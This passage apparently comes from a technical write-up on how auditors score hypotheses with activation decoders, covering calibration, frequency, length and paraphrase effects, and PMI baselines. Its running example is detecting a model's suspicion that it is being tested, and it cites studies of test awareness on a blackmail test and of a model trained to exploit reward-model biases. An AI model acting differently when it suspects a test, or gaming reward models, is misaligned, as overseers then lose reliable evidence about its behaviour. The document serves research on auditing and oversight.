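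The cost also splits into a part due to poor discrimination and a part due to poor calibration. The first is the cost that remains after adjusting the ratios to make it as low as possible without changing their order, and the second is the amount this adjustment removes. For the inflated method above, dividing the odds for each confidence by the prior odds of 4 to 6 gives ratios of 28.5 for the true claims and 8.5 for the false ones. The resulting cost is 1.65, higher than if the method had reported a ratio of 1 for every claim, and all of it comes from poor calibration.

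Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, searched 136 publications for a log likelihood ratio cost below which a system counts as good, and found none. In speaker recognition alone, the best reported values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. They warn that the dataset may affect the value more than the method does, and recommend shared benchmark datasets. The same advice would apply to decoders.

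### Four comparisons

Auditors compare decoder scores in four ways, which are not equally safe. As a simplification, suppose that a score is a sum of separate terms:

$$S = W + u_{\text{sentence}} + u_{\text{activation}} + u_{\text{question}} + u_{\text{setup}}$$

Here $W$ is the support the activation gives the hypothesis, and the setup is the choice of layer and decoder. The other terms are nuisances. Subtracting one score from another cancels any nuisance term they share. The remaining nuisance terms must be equal, or the auditor has to correct for them.

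| Comparison | What cancels | What must be equal or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Several hypotheses on one activation | Activation, question, setup | How common, long and easily paraphrased each sentence is |
| One hypothesis on several activations | Sentence, question, setup | How strongly each activation favours other answers |
| Answers to different questions | Activation, setup | What kind of answer each question invites, and the sentence term if the wording changes |
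| Different layers or decoders | Little that one can rely on | How readable the information is at each layer, and each decoder's own habits |

Auditors most often want to rank hypotheses about one activation, but the sentence term makes these rankings unreliable. In the recurring example, the scores of the two sentences about a test differ by 8 nats. The activation should support both sentences about equally, so nearly all of that difference must come from their wording.

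Comparing one sentence's scores across activations is safer, since its length and frequency stay the same. But its score can still change because other sentences compete with it for probability. If the user pastes in a long program, the decoder may move probability to sentences about code, and "This is a test." could fall from -6.0 to -8.0 even though the model's suspicion hasn't changed. The auditor also has to sample comparable token positions. On the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found test awareness in a smaller share of transcripts using NLA descriptions than by looking for suspicions the model had written down. They had sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, and the written suspicion took up a small part of each response.

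Changing the question is riskier. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers into question-answering oracles, simple rewordings moved the evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction. One example was changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to the leading question "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" These scores were grades for the oracles' answers, not log probabilities of a fixed sentence, so the effect on decoder scores could differ in size. The researchers think their minimal training on a single narrow dataset probably made the problem worse. But when the answer changes, the probabilities behind it have changed too, so an auditor should keep the question fixed or check that a result survives several wordings.

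Scores from different layers are the hardest to compare, because the layers where an oracle can read the same information vary between models. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could read the hidden word at each layer. On Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, it could do so between about layers 37 and 58, and its accuracy before layer 28 was at chance. On Gemma-2-9B, it could read the word only up to about the halfway point. A low score at the middle layer would therefore mean different things for these two models. Information can also change form between layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade answers during training. Descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while those from NLAs two thirds of the way up mentioned only particular biases, such as a fondness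 for chocolate in recipes.

Even the software can affect whether scores are comparable. Torrielli and colleagues found that with one implementation of attention, the activations of Qwen3.6-27B had a cosine similarity to the reference of only 0.87 to 0.97. Raw scores from different decoders also have no common scale, because each decoder has its own training data and its own tendency towards over- or underconfidence.

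### Repairs fitted on labelled examples

Guo and colleagues give one reason why neural networks are often overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more certain. On one image benchmark, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse because the network's probabilities were deteriorating. A simple rescaling after training corrected much of the error in those probabilities.

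Torrielli and colleagues tried four such repairs on oracles. Three of them are short formulas. With $z = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$ for the log odds of the original confidence and $\sigma$ for the function that turns log odds back into a probability, they are:

- temperature scaling, $\sigma(z/T)$, which moves all confidences towards or away from 50%;
- Platt scaling, $\sigma(az+b)$, which can also shift them up or down;
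- beta calibration, $\sigma(a\log c - b\log(1-c) + k)$, which can treat high and low confidences differently.

Practitioners usually choose the constants by minimising the NLL on labelled examples. The fourth repair, isotonic regression, replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and starts with their labels, 1 for true and 0 for false. Wherever a higher-scoring example has a lower value than its neighbour, it replaces both values with their average, repeating this until no value is out of order. For example, labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.

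Temperature scaling can't correct the inflated method, because its confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 both stay above 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling with $a = 5$ and $b = -11.7$ turns them into 0.95 and 0.05.

The labelled examples must not come from the decoder's own training data, where its confidences look better than they will on new cases. Ferrer and Ramos add that the examples should resemble the cases the system will face in use, since a mismatch seems to harm calibration more than discrimination. Torrielli and colleagues measured the effect of a mild mismatch on Qwen3-8B. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the answer's probability to 0.02 when they fitted and tested it on random halves of the data, but only to 0.13 when the two halves had different secret words, which is closer to the situation of an auditor with a new hypothesis.

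The labels also determine what the recalibrated confidence measures. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. If the labels record which prompts came from a test suite, recalibration gives a calibrated probability that a prompt came from one, which is a claim about the input rather than the model's belief.

A low ECE after such recalibration is weak evidence that the original score was informative. When Torrielli and colleagues asked the Qwen3-8B oracle to write its confidence as a number, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. Platt scaling still brought the ECE below 0.01 on the random split, because it fitted the curve to the base rate in the labels.

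No repair of this kind can fix a bad ranking. If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(c_i) > f(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$, so every term in the formula for AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can turn some pairs into ties, but it can't put a wrongly ordered pair the right way round. (Platt scaling with a negative $a$ reverses the whole order, which helps only if the scores ranked the claims backwards.)

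This limit applies when the auditor uses the same function for all scores. In the recurring example, any increasing function keeps "This is a test." (-6.0) ahead of "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." (-14.0). A separate correction for each sentence can change the order. If the auditor adds 10 nats to every score of the longer sentence and nothing to the shorter one, the longer sentence moves ahead, at -4.0. Whether the new order is better depends on how closely those 10 nats match the amount by which the wording had lowered the longer sentence's score.

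## How frequency, length and paraphrase change the score

In the recurring example, "This is a test." scores 8 nats higher than "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation.", although the two sentences make almost the same claim. To see where such a gap comes from, let $c$ be the set of all sentences that state the same claim as $s$. The decoder score then splits exactly into two parts:

$$S(s \mid h, q) = \log p(c \mid h, q) + \log p(s \mid c, h, q)$$

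The log-likelihood score is the sum of two parts. The first is the log probability that the decoder states the claim in any wording. The second is the log of the share of that probability that goes to this particular wording, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Rare words, extra words and many alternative wordings all reduce this share. Frequency also affects the first part, because some claims are common answers whatever the activation contains.

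### Frequency

A decoder that has learned nothing from activations minimizes its training loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so it ranks hypotheses purely by how common they are. A real decoder does better, but the less it can read from an activation, the closer its scores come to that ranking. If the training answers contain "test" 20 times as often as "evaluation" in the same position, an uninformative activation gives "test" a lead of 3.0 nats, the same lead that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would give it. This problem especially affects auditors because they use rare words such as "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). *FreqBLiMP* (2026) notes that a small number of words make up most text and that most words are rare.

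Linguists met the same problem when they tried to predict from a language model how acceptable people find a sentence. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable. Their best overall correction for whole sentences was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

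$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p(s) - \log p_u(s)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sentence and $p_u(s)$ is its unigram probability, the product of the frequencies of its words in a large corpus. Subtracting $\log p_u$ compensates for rare words, and dividing by $n$ compensates for length.

To test SLOR, Lau and colleagues machine-translated 2,500 sentences from English Wikipedia into another language and back, which introduced errors of varying severity, and asked crowd workers to rate the results. A recurrent neural network's raw log probabilities correlated at 0.44 with the average ratings, and SLOR raised this to 0.57. (A single human rater reached about 0.75.) But on 133 example sentences written by linguists, most of them shorter than ten words, SLOR lowered the same network's correlation from 0.35 to 0.25. Audit hypotheses are about that short, so an auditor can't assume that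 SLOR helps.

SLOR also gives the frequency term the same weight for every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced the fixed weights with two constants that they fitted to human ratings of 1,450 sentences:

$$\frac{\log p(s) - \beta \log p_u(s) + \gamma}{n}$$

SLOR is the special case $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$. The best $\beta$ was below 1 for every model, so SLOR corrects too much for frequency. The best $\beta$ was lower for larger models, but all of them still needed some correction. Fitting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ improved the correlation by up to 0.17 over SLOR, with the biggest gains on large models. Tjuatja and colleagues explain the trend by showing that larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but predictable in a chemistry article,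 so the score from a model that uses context well needs little correction for the word's rarity.

The size of the correction can decide which hypothesis ranks first. Suppose the unigram log probabilities are -26 for "This is a test." and -50 for "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." (invented values), and set $\gamma$ to zero. With $\beta = 1$ the longer sentence scores higher, 5.1 to 4.0, but with $\beta = 0.3$ the shorter one does, 0.36 to 0.14. Tjuatja and colleagues could fit $\beta$ because they had human ratings. An auditor would need activations for which the correct hypothesis is known, and would have to repeat the fit for each decoder.

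Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a theory of why such corrections only go so far. They treat a sentence as the result of choosing a message $m$ and then expressing it either grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

A grammatical sentence can get a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if its message is improbable. GPT-2, for example, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. If two sentences have nearly the same message, the message's probability, $P(m)$, cancels and the comparison is informative about grammar. Hu and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences that differ by one error, and the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one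 about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by score, the AUROC was at most 0.75 for raw probability, SLOR and three other transformations.

An auditor, by contrast, wants to measure the message and exclude the effect of how it is expressed, but the lesson about matched comparisons still applies. "The assistant suspects a test." and "The assistant suspects a prank." have the same length and frame, so they differ only in meaning and in the frequencies of "test" and "prank". But correcting for word frequency doesn't account for how common a whole claim is. "The user wants help with code." may score well because many training conversations are about code. Correcting for that requires the probability of the whole sentence without the activation, as in pointwise mutual information.

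### Length

The probability of a sentence is a product with one factor per token, and each factor is at most one, so adding a token cannot raise the score.

Machine translation provides an extreme example of scores favouring short text. Translation programs normally look for a high-scoring translation with beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the true highest-scoring translation instead. Scores only fall as a translation grows, so they could discard any partial translation that already scored below a complete one, along with all its continuations. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the highest-scoring German translation was empty. This was true of almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens, and even with a highly optimised system it was true of 25.8% of sentences. When Stahlberg and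 Byrne required a translation to have more than a quarter as many tokens as the source, many of the new highest-scoring translations were still less than half as long as the source.

A fairly accurate translation model could give its highest score to the empty string, although Stahlberg and Byrne call this a massive failure of the models. Suppose that 0.1% of the training pairs have a missing translation and that a model has learned this rate. It then gives the empty translation a probability of 0.1%. A good 40-token translation with an average loss of only 0.2 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%, because the model spreads its probability over many good translations. The empty string therefore scores higher than any other single string, even though the model gives nearly all its probability to real translations. A short answer from an activation oracle can score highest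 for the same reason.

The usual remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens or characters. These are the results for the recurring example:

| | Sentence | Tokens | Characters | Score (nats) | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "This is a test." | 5 | 15 | -6.0 | -1.20 | -0.40 |
| B | "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." | 7 | 43 | -14.0 | -2.00 | -0.33 |
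| C | "The user wants help with code." | 7 | 30 | -5.0 | -0.71 | -0.17 |

C ranks first in both columns, but A ranks above B per token and below it per character, because B consists of long words that each take up one token. The activation is the same in both columns, so this change in the ranking can't reflect any evidence.

Padding a sentence can also raise its score when the total is divided by length. Suppose the auditor extends B to "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation, and is responding to the user accordingly." If the eight extra tokens each have a log-probability of -0.2 nats, the total falls to -15.6, but the average rises from -2.00 to -1.04, which is better than A's -1.20. The extension moves B from last place to second, even though the longer sentence makes an additional claim and so can't be more likely to be true than the original.

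Lau and colleagues had a good reason to divide, because a long sentence isn't more or less acceptable just for being long. When they subtracted the unigram term without dividing, the correlation on the Wikipedia sentences dropped from 0.57 to 0.33. But the weight of evidence is a total, and it doesn't become smaller when someone states the hypothesis in more words. Suppose every token costs a fixed $k$ nats and the activation contributes $W$, so that $S = W - kn$. Dividing by $n$ gives

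$$\frac{S}{n} = \frac{W}{n} - k$$

If $W$ is 3.0 nats, it contributes 0.60 to the average of a five-token sentence and 0.43 to that of a seven-token sentence, although the evidence is equally strong. Adding $kn$ to the score would recover $W$, but $k$ is hard to find and isn't really constant, since a predictable "a" lowers the score much less than a surprising "staged" does. Choosing $k = 4$ because it makes A and B equal would assume the answer, and it would also increase C's lead over A from 1 nat to 9.

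Stahlberg and Byrne write that length normalization has no probabilistic justification. In their experiments, it gave translations of about the right length but didn't make exact search better than ordinary beam search. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as the assumption that a model's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on the length of its answer, which is sometimes approximately true. Tjuatja and colleagues found a positive $\gamma$ for every model, which means that dividing by length overcorrects and favours long sentences.

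Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tentatively explain why dividing a sentence's score by its number of tokens often works anyway. The usual method of splitting text into tokens tends to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens crudely estimates how improbable a sentence is in general. Dividing by that number then acts a little like a frequency correction. If this is right, an auditor would do better to estimate the general improbability directly.

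More recently, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. Both had access to the same knowledge, so they should have scored about equally. On school science questions, raw log probability put the English model 5.3 percentage points ahead. Dividing by the number of characters widened the gap to 5.9 points, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0. When the models had to write the answers themselves, their scores were nearly equal, at 33.1% and 33.2%.

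### Paraphrase

The decoder divides a claim's probability among all the ways of wording it, so the wording the auditor chose gets only a share. If the decoder has $K$ equally probable wordings for a claim, each scores $\log K$ below the claim as a whole. With 20 wordings, the difference is 3.0 nats.

Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface form competition. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a language model assigns much more probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. This leaves less probability for "Whirlpool bath", which can then score below "Puddle". Another example is a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada", but if the option is written as "U.S. of A.", it scores "Canada" higher.

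Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item begins "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The model gave the first a higher probability, although bars usually close at fixed times. The researchers then reversed the item, giving the model "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" and scoring "the bar closed" as the continuation of each. Since the scored string is always the same, the options no longer compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability from about -16 to about -20 in the original direction but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

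Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than their method, a form of pointwise mutual information. The overall results support this less clearly than the example does. Reversing the questions raised raw probability's score by one to four points for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one, and lowered it slightly for three, including the largest. The reversal also made the sentences less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

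Comparing one fixed sentence across two activations similarly reduces the competition, but the wording's share $p(s \mid c, h, q)$ can still change with the activation. If the target model is reading a legal contract, the decoder may shift probability from "test" to "evaluation" because the text is formal. "This is a test." would then score lower even if the model's estimate that it is being tested had not changed.

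Janeiro and colleagues measured how much wording matters by having Claude paraphrase the answer options. When they replaced only the correct answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase, accuracy rose by about 8 points for a one-billion-parameter model and by about 14 points for models with three and eight billion. Some increase was guaranteed, since the best of several wordings can't score lower than the original. When they did the same for only the wrong answers, accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points. An auditor who tries six wordings of the hypothesis they favour and one of each alternative will give that hypothesis a similar boost, whatever the activation contains. Janeiro and colleagues recommend scoring up to six wordings of every option and comparing each option's best score. This reduced the gap between models with the same knowledge but didn't always eliminate it.

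Another approach is to make the decoder use the wordings on the list. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. Let $M$ be the total probability of the listed answers. Synonyms outside the list can have at most the remaining $1 - M$, so they can't change which answer wins if

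$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two listed answers. For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", the total for "Puddle" would be 0.45, and "Whirlpool bath" would still win. In the recurring example, the three sentences have 0.9% of the probability between them, and C leads A by 0.4 percentage points. The other 99.1% could easily reverse their order.

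Wiegreffe and colleagues found that they could raise $M$ to nearly 100% by including the options and one worked example in the prompt. When they gave two worked examples to models trained to follow instructions, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers. But raising $M$ didn't always improve accuracy. They compared different prompts and numbers of examples on three question sets. For the instruction-trained model FLAN-T5, the settings that put more probability on the listed answers were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on all three sets. For OPT 30B, which had learned only to predict the next token, the correlation was -0.84 on one set and -0.91 on another, so the settings that put more probability on the listed answers were mostly less accurate on those two sets.

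Another of their tests helps explain this. When they showed the models the options without the question, the options still received 67% of the probability on average, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised the options' total probability by only 3 points but accuracy by 12. A model can infer from the list what an answer looks like, but it needs the question to choose the right one. Similarly, an auditor who puts the hypotheses into the oracle's prompt could get a high total even if the oracle read nothing from the activation.

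### Adding up the wordings

If the probability of a claim is divided among its wordings, the natural repair is to add it up again:

$$p(c \mid h, q) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid h, q)$$

Since it is impossible to list every wording, Kuhn and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. They use a language model to generate several answers to the same question, then group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same cluster if a smaller language model classifies each as entailing the other in the context of the question. Adding the probabilities within each cluster gives a distribution over meanings. The entropy of that distribution, called semantic entropy, measures the model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer rather than the wording.

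They give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers into one meaning with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a simpler variant that counts how many samples have each meaning, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities.

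An auditor could apply this to an activation oracle by sampling 20 answers and counting those that mention a test. The method works well for claims the oracle makes often, but much less well for rare ones. If the probabilities of all the wordings that mention a test add up to 6%, there is a 29% chance that none of the 20 answers contains one. Sampling also requires generating 20 answers per activation, whereas scoring a written sentence takes one forward pass. A compromise that takes less compute is to write several paraphrases, score each and add the probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the true total, provided that no paraphrase is the beginning of another, and how close it comes depends on how well the auditor guesses the decoder's preferred wordings.

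The clusters are also uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 mostly short answers by hand and found their method right 92.7% of the time on one set of trivia questions and 95.5% on a set of questions about short passages. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several clustering methods with a human's groupings and found agreement scores between about 0.6 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

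Sometimes there is no right way to group paraphrases. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases often differ slightly in meaning, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a language model to give them similar probabilities. Unlike "This is a test.", "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." means that the assistant has only a suspicion and that someone arranged the situation. Part of the 8-nat gap may therefore be a real difference between the claims, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

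### Overlapping hypotheses

Even a perfect sum over a claim's wordings leaves a problem, because different claims can be true together. Kuhn and colleagues point out that most machine learning systems have mutually exclusive outputs, as when an image in one class isn't in another. Strings are also mutually exclusive, since the decoder gives one answer at a time, but the claims they express often aren't. If claims A and C are both true, an oracle that answers with A still has not answered with C.

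Because the probabilities of all sentences can't total more than 1, at most $1/\epsilon$ sentences can have a probability above $\epsilon$, as Lau and colleagues observe. So at most 100 complete answers can have more than 1% each, however many true things there are to report about an activation. Joining claims makes the mismatch worse. If two claims are each 90% likely to be true, the probability that both are true is at least 80%. But Lau and colleagues note that the probability of two sentences joined by a conjunction may be only slightly higher than the product of their separate probabilities. For A and C that product is $e^{-11}$, about 1/400 of the probability of C alone and 1/150 of that of A alone.

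String probabilities can also violate entailment. If the user is a child, then the user is a person, so the second claim must be at least as probable as the first. An oracle might nevertheless score "The user is a child." at -3.0 and "The user is a person." at -9.0 (invented values), because hardly any training answers would state that the user is a person. The oracle has correctly learned which answers people consider worth giving, and a general claim is often less worth giving than a specific one. An auditor would be mistaken to read the scores as the probabilities of the claims.

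Rescaling over a list can't fix this. Suppose the true probabilities of A, B and C are 90%, 90% and 95%. They add up to 275%, so rescaling would turn even these correct values into 33%, 33% and 35%. The rescaled percentages can equal the true probabilities only if those probabilities add up to 100%, as they always do when exactly one claim on the list must be true. The result also depends on how many times a claim appears on the list. If the auditor adds another wording of A that also scores -6.0, A falls from 27% to 21%, and C falls from 73% to 58%.

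Replacing the list with every combination of the hypotheses (a test and code, a test without code, code without a test, and neither) would make the options mutually exclusive, but ten hypotheses would require 1,024 combinations, most of which would be worded unlike anything in the training data. Clustering by mutual entailment merges two hypotheses only if they mean the same thing, so it leaves "a test" and "a test of its honesty" in separate clusters, although every test of honesty is a test.

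For nested claims, entailment in one direction works better. The auditor can add up the probability of every answer that entails the hypothesis $H$:

$$m(H) = \sum_{s \,\text{entails}\, H} p(s \mid h, q)$$

If $H_1$ entails $H_2$, every answer that entails $H_1$ also entails $H_2$, so $m(H_1)$ cannot exceed $m(H_2)$. The share of sampled answers that entail $H$ estimates $m(H)$. But $m(H)$ is still the probability that the oracle brings up a claim, which can be far below the probability that the claim is true. If 2 of 20 answers mention a test and the other 18 discuss only the code, $m(H)$ is about 10%, even though those 18 answers are compatible with a suspicion of a test.

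A separate yes/no question for each hypothesis avoids this, because "No" explicitly denies the claim and the oracle can't just leave it unmentioned. "Yes" and "No" are also mutually exclusive and cover every case, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives a number that could be the probability of the claim. That number may be inaccurate, but the auditor can check whether the answers to related questions are consistent without labelled examples. Suppose the oracle gives "Yes" 60% when asked whether the model suspects a test of its honesty, and 40% when asked whether it suspects any test at all. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because suspecting a test of honesty implies suspecting a test.

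## Subtracting a baseline: pointwise mutual information and contextual calibration

A sentence's length and the frequency of its words only hint at how improbable the decoder finds it in general. An auditor can measure this directly by scoring the sentence a second time without the activation. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the difference between the two scores:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(s;h) = \log p(s \mid h, q) - \log p(s \mid q)$$

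The subtracted term, $\log p(s \mid q)$, is the baseline. PMI is positive if the activation made the sentence more probable and negative if it made the sentence less probable. (What to put in the activation's place is a problem of its own. Here the baseline is simply given.)

### From belief to support

The joint probability of a sentence and an activation factors in two ways:

$$p(s \mid h, q)\,p(h \mid q) = p(h \mid s, q)\,p(s \mid q)$$

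Dividing both sides by $p(h \mid q)\,p(s \mid q)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(s \mid h, q)}{p(s \mid q)} = \log\frac{p(h \mid s, q)}{p(h \mid q)}$$

The left side is PMI. The right side compares the activation's probability when $s$ is the answer with its overall probability. Subtracting the baseline turns a score that resembles a posterior into a measure of relative support. When two sentences are scored on the same activation, $p(h \mid q)$ cancels, so the difference between their PMIs is a log likelihood ratio. Each hypothesis in that ratio is that the answer is exactly the sentence $s$, which is narrower than the hypothesis that the claim is true.

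PMI is close to the weight of evidence, but it compares the hypothesis with the average case instead of with its negation. The earlier activation is 20 times more probable if the target model suspects a test. If the answers track the truth and suspicion occurs in 1% of conversations, the PMI of "Yes" is 2.8 nats, just under the weight of evidence of 3.0. If suspicion instead occurs in half of them, the PMI is only 0.6, because the average case already includes so much suspicion. For a yes/no question, the auditor can avoid this problem by subtracting the PMI of "No" from the PMI of "Yes", which gives 3.0 in both cases.

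The identity holds only if the two scores come from one coherent joint distribution, so the baseline must equal the average of $p(s \mid h, q)$ over all the activations the decoder might receive. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026), which applies the same kind of reversal to AI agents, explicitly assumes this coherence and calls it an idealization. An oracle's training does not enforce this coherence, because the oracle always has an activation to read.

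Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured how far seven recent language models depart from coherence by asking them for the probability of an event and, separately, for the numbers from which it can be calculated. The stated and calculated probabilities differed by an average of 0.08 log-odds for the most coherent model and 0.37 for the least, or about 2 and 9 percentage points near 50%. The models wrote these probabilities down, so the test is only indirect evidence about the probabilities they assign to strings.

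The reversed cause-and-effect questions of Holtzman and colleagues give a more direct sign. If a model were coherent, the answer with the highest PMI would also be the one that makes the question most probable. The largest GPT-3 model got 89.2% of the original items right by PMI and 83.6% of the reversed ones. Part of that gap may come from the rewording, because "so" and "because" are not exact inverses.

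Holtzman and colleagues also found that estimates of a string's probability without any context "vary wildly". GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no training in judging isolated excerpts, and many answers are extremely rare on the web. They therefore kept a little context in the baseline:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\mathrm{domain}})}$$

In domain-conditional PMI, $x$ is the full question, $y$ is an answer, and $x_{\mathrm{domain}}$ is a short phrase that indicates what kind of text should follow. For "The bar closed because", the phrase is "because". An oracle's baseline is already domain-conditional if the auditor leaves the question $q$ in the prompt.

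### The running example with baselines

Suppose the three sentences from the recurring example have the following baselines (invented, like the scores):

| | Sentence | Score | Baseline | PMI | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "This is a test." | -6.0 | -7.0 | +1.0 | 2.7 times |
| B | "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." | -14.0 | -19.0 | +5.0 | 148 times |
| C | "The user wants help with code." | -5.0 | -5.5 | +0.5 | 1.6 times |

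Ranking by PMI instead of raw score reverses the order. B moves from last to first, and C drops to last because the decoder would often mention code whatever the activation contained.

PMI also separates over tokens, as in the formula that *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(s;h) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, h, q)}{p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, q)}$$

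An auditor can use the per-token differences to see where the support comes from. The five tokens of "This is a test." had log probabilities of -2.5, -0.6, -0.7, -2.1 and -0.1. If their baselines are -2.4, -0.6, -0.7, -3.2 and -0.1, the differences are -0.1, 0, 0, +1.1 and 0. "This" had the lowest log probability but contributes almost nothing after the subtraction, and the support comes from "test", which carries the meaning.

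For a single sentence and a fixed question, the baseline is the same number for every activation. Subtracting it doesn't change the order of the activations, so the AUROC stays the same. PMI can improve a ranking of different hypotheses, but it can't help an auditor find which of 1,000 transcripts show the most suspicion of a test.

### When the wording cancels out

A and B make almost the same claim, yet their PMIs differ by 4 nats. Raw scores differed by 8, so the subtraction has halved the gap and reversed its direction. To see why a gap remains, let $c$ again be the set of all sentences that state the claim, and split both scores into the claim and its wording:

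$$\mathrm{PMI}(s;h) = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(c \mid h, q)}{p(c \mid q)}}_{\text{support for the claim}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(s \mid c, h, q)}{p(s \mid c, q)}}_{\text{change in wording}}$$

The wording term is zero only if the choice of wording, given the meaning, does not depend on the activation. If that holds for every wording, every paraphrase of a claim has the same PMI, however rare or long it is. This is a much better guarantee than length normalization offers, but A and B don't meet its condition. If they mean the same thing, at least one of their wording terms isn't zero.

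Pooling the two sentences shows which PMI to believe. The decoder's total probability for A and B is $e^{-6} + e^{-14}$ with the activation and $e^{-7} + e^{-19}$ without it. The log of the ratio is +1.0003, practically the PMI of A alone. In general,

$$e^{\mathrm{PMI}(c;h)} = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid c, q)\,e^{\mathrm{PMI}(s;h)}$$

so the pooled value is an average in which each wording counts in proportion to its baseline share. B has 0.0006% of the pair's probability in the baseline, so it hardly counts. With the activation its share is 0.03%, about 55 times as much. If A and B are the only wordings, then 1.0 of B's 5.0 nats is support for the claim, and the other 4.0 come from the decoder's move towards B's wording.

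As with the legal contract earlier, such a move could have a trivial cause. If the target model is reading a report that contains the words "staged" and "evaluation", B could gain far more than A even if the model suspected nothing. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because the information about those words comes from the activation.

An auditor with several paraphrases should therefore combine them before subtracting the baseline. Adding their probabilities gives the pooled value. The auditor could instead use the score of the best-scoring wording, as Janeiro and colleagues do for raw scores. If the auditor picks that wording separately with and without the activation, the result here is close to the pooled one, since -6.0 minus -7.0 is +1.0. Computing a PMI for each paraphrase and keeping the highest would give +5.0.

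Janeiro and colleagues' results suggest that the condition also fails in practice. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, PMI narrowed the gap between the equally knowledgeable English and Spanish models only from 5.3 to 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%.

### Why rare strings get high PMI

PMI tends to favour rare strings. A probability can't exceed 1, so PMI can't exceed $-\log p(s \mid q)$, which is higher for sentences that are rarer in the baseline. This limit is 5.5 nats for C, 7.0 for A and 19.0 for B.

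A tiny increase in probability can also give a rare sentence a high PMI. Suppose an unfamiliar activation carries no information about tests and only makes the decoder spread its probability a little more widely, so that the probabilities of A and B each increase by 0.000001. A's PMI would be 0.001 and B's would be +5.2. An auditor who sorts a long list of hypotheses by PMI will tend to find the rare ones at the top for this reason alone.

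Errors in the baseline have a similar effect. If the correct baseline for B were -15.0 instead of -19.0, its PMI would be +1.0, the same as A's. The two baselines differ by 0.00003 percentage points of probability, and ordinary training does little to make a decoder accurate at that scale. Because a lower baseline raises the PMI, the sentences whose baselines the decoder underestimates most will move up the ranking.

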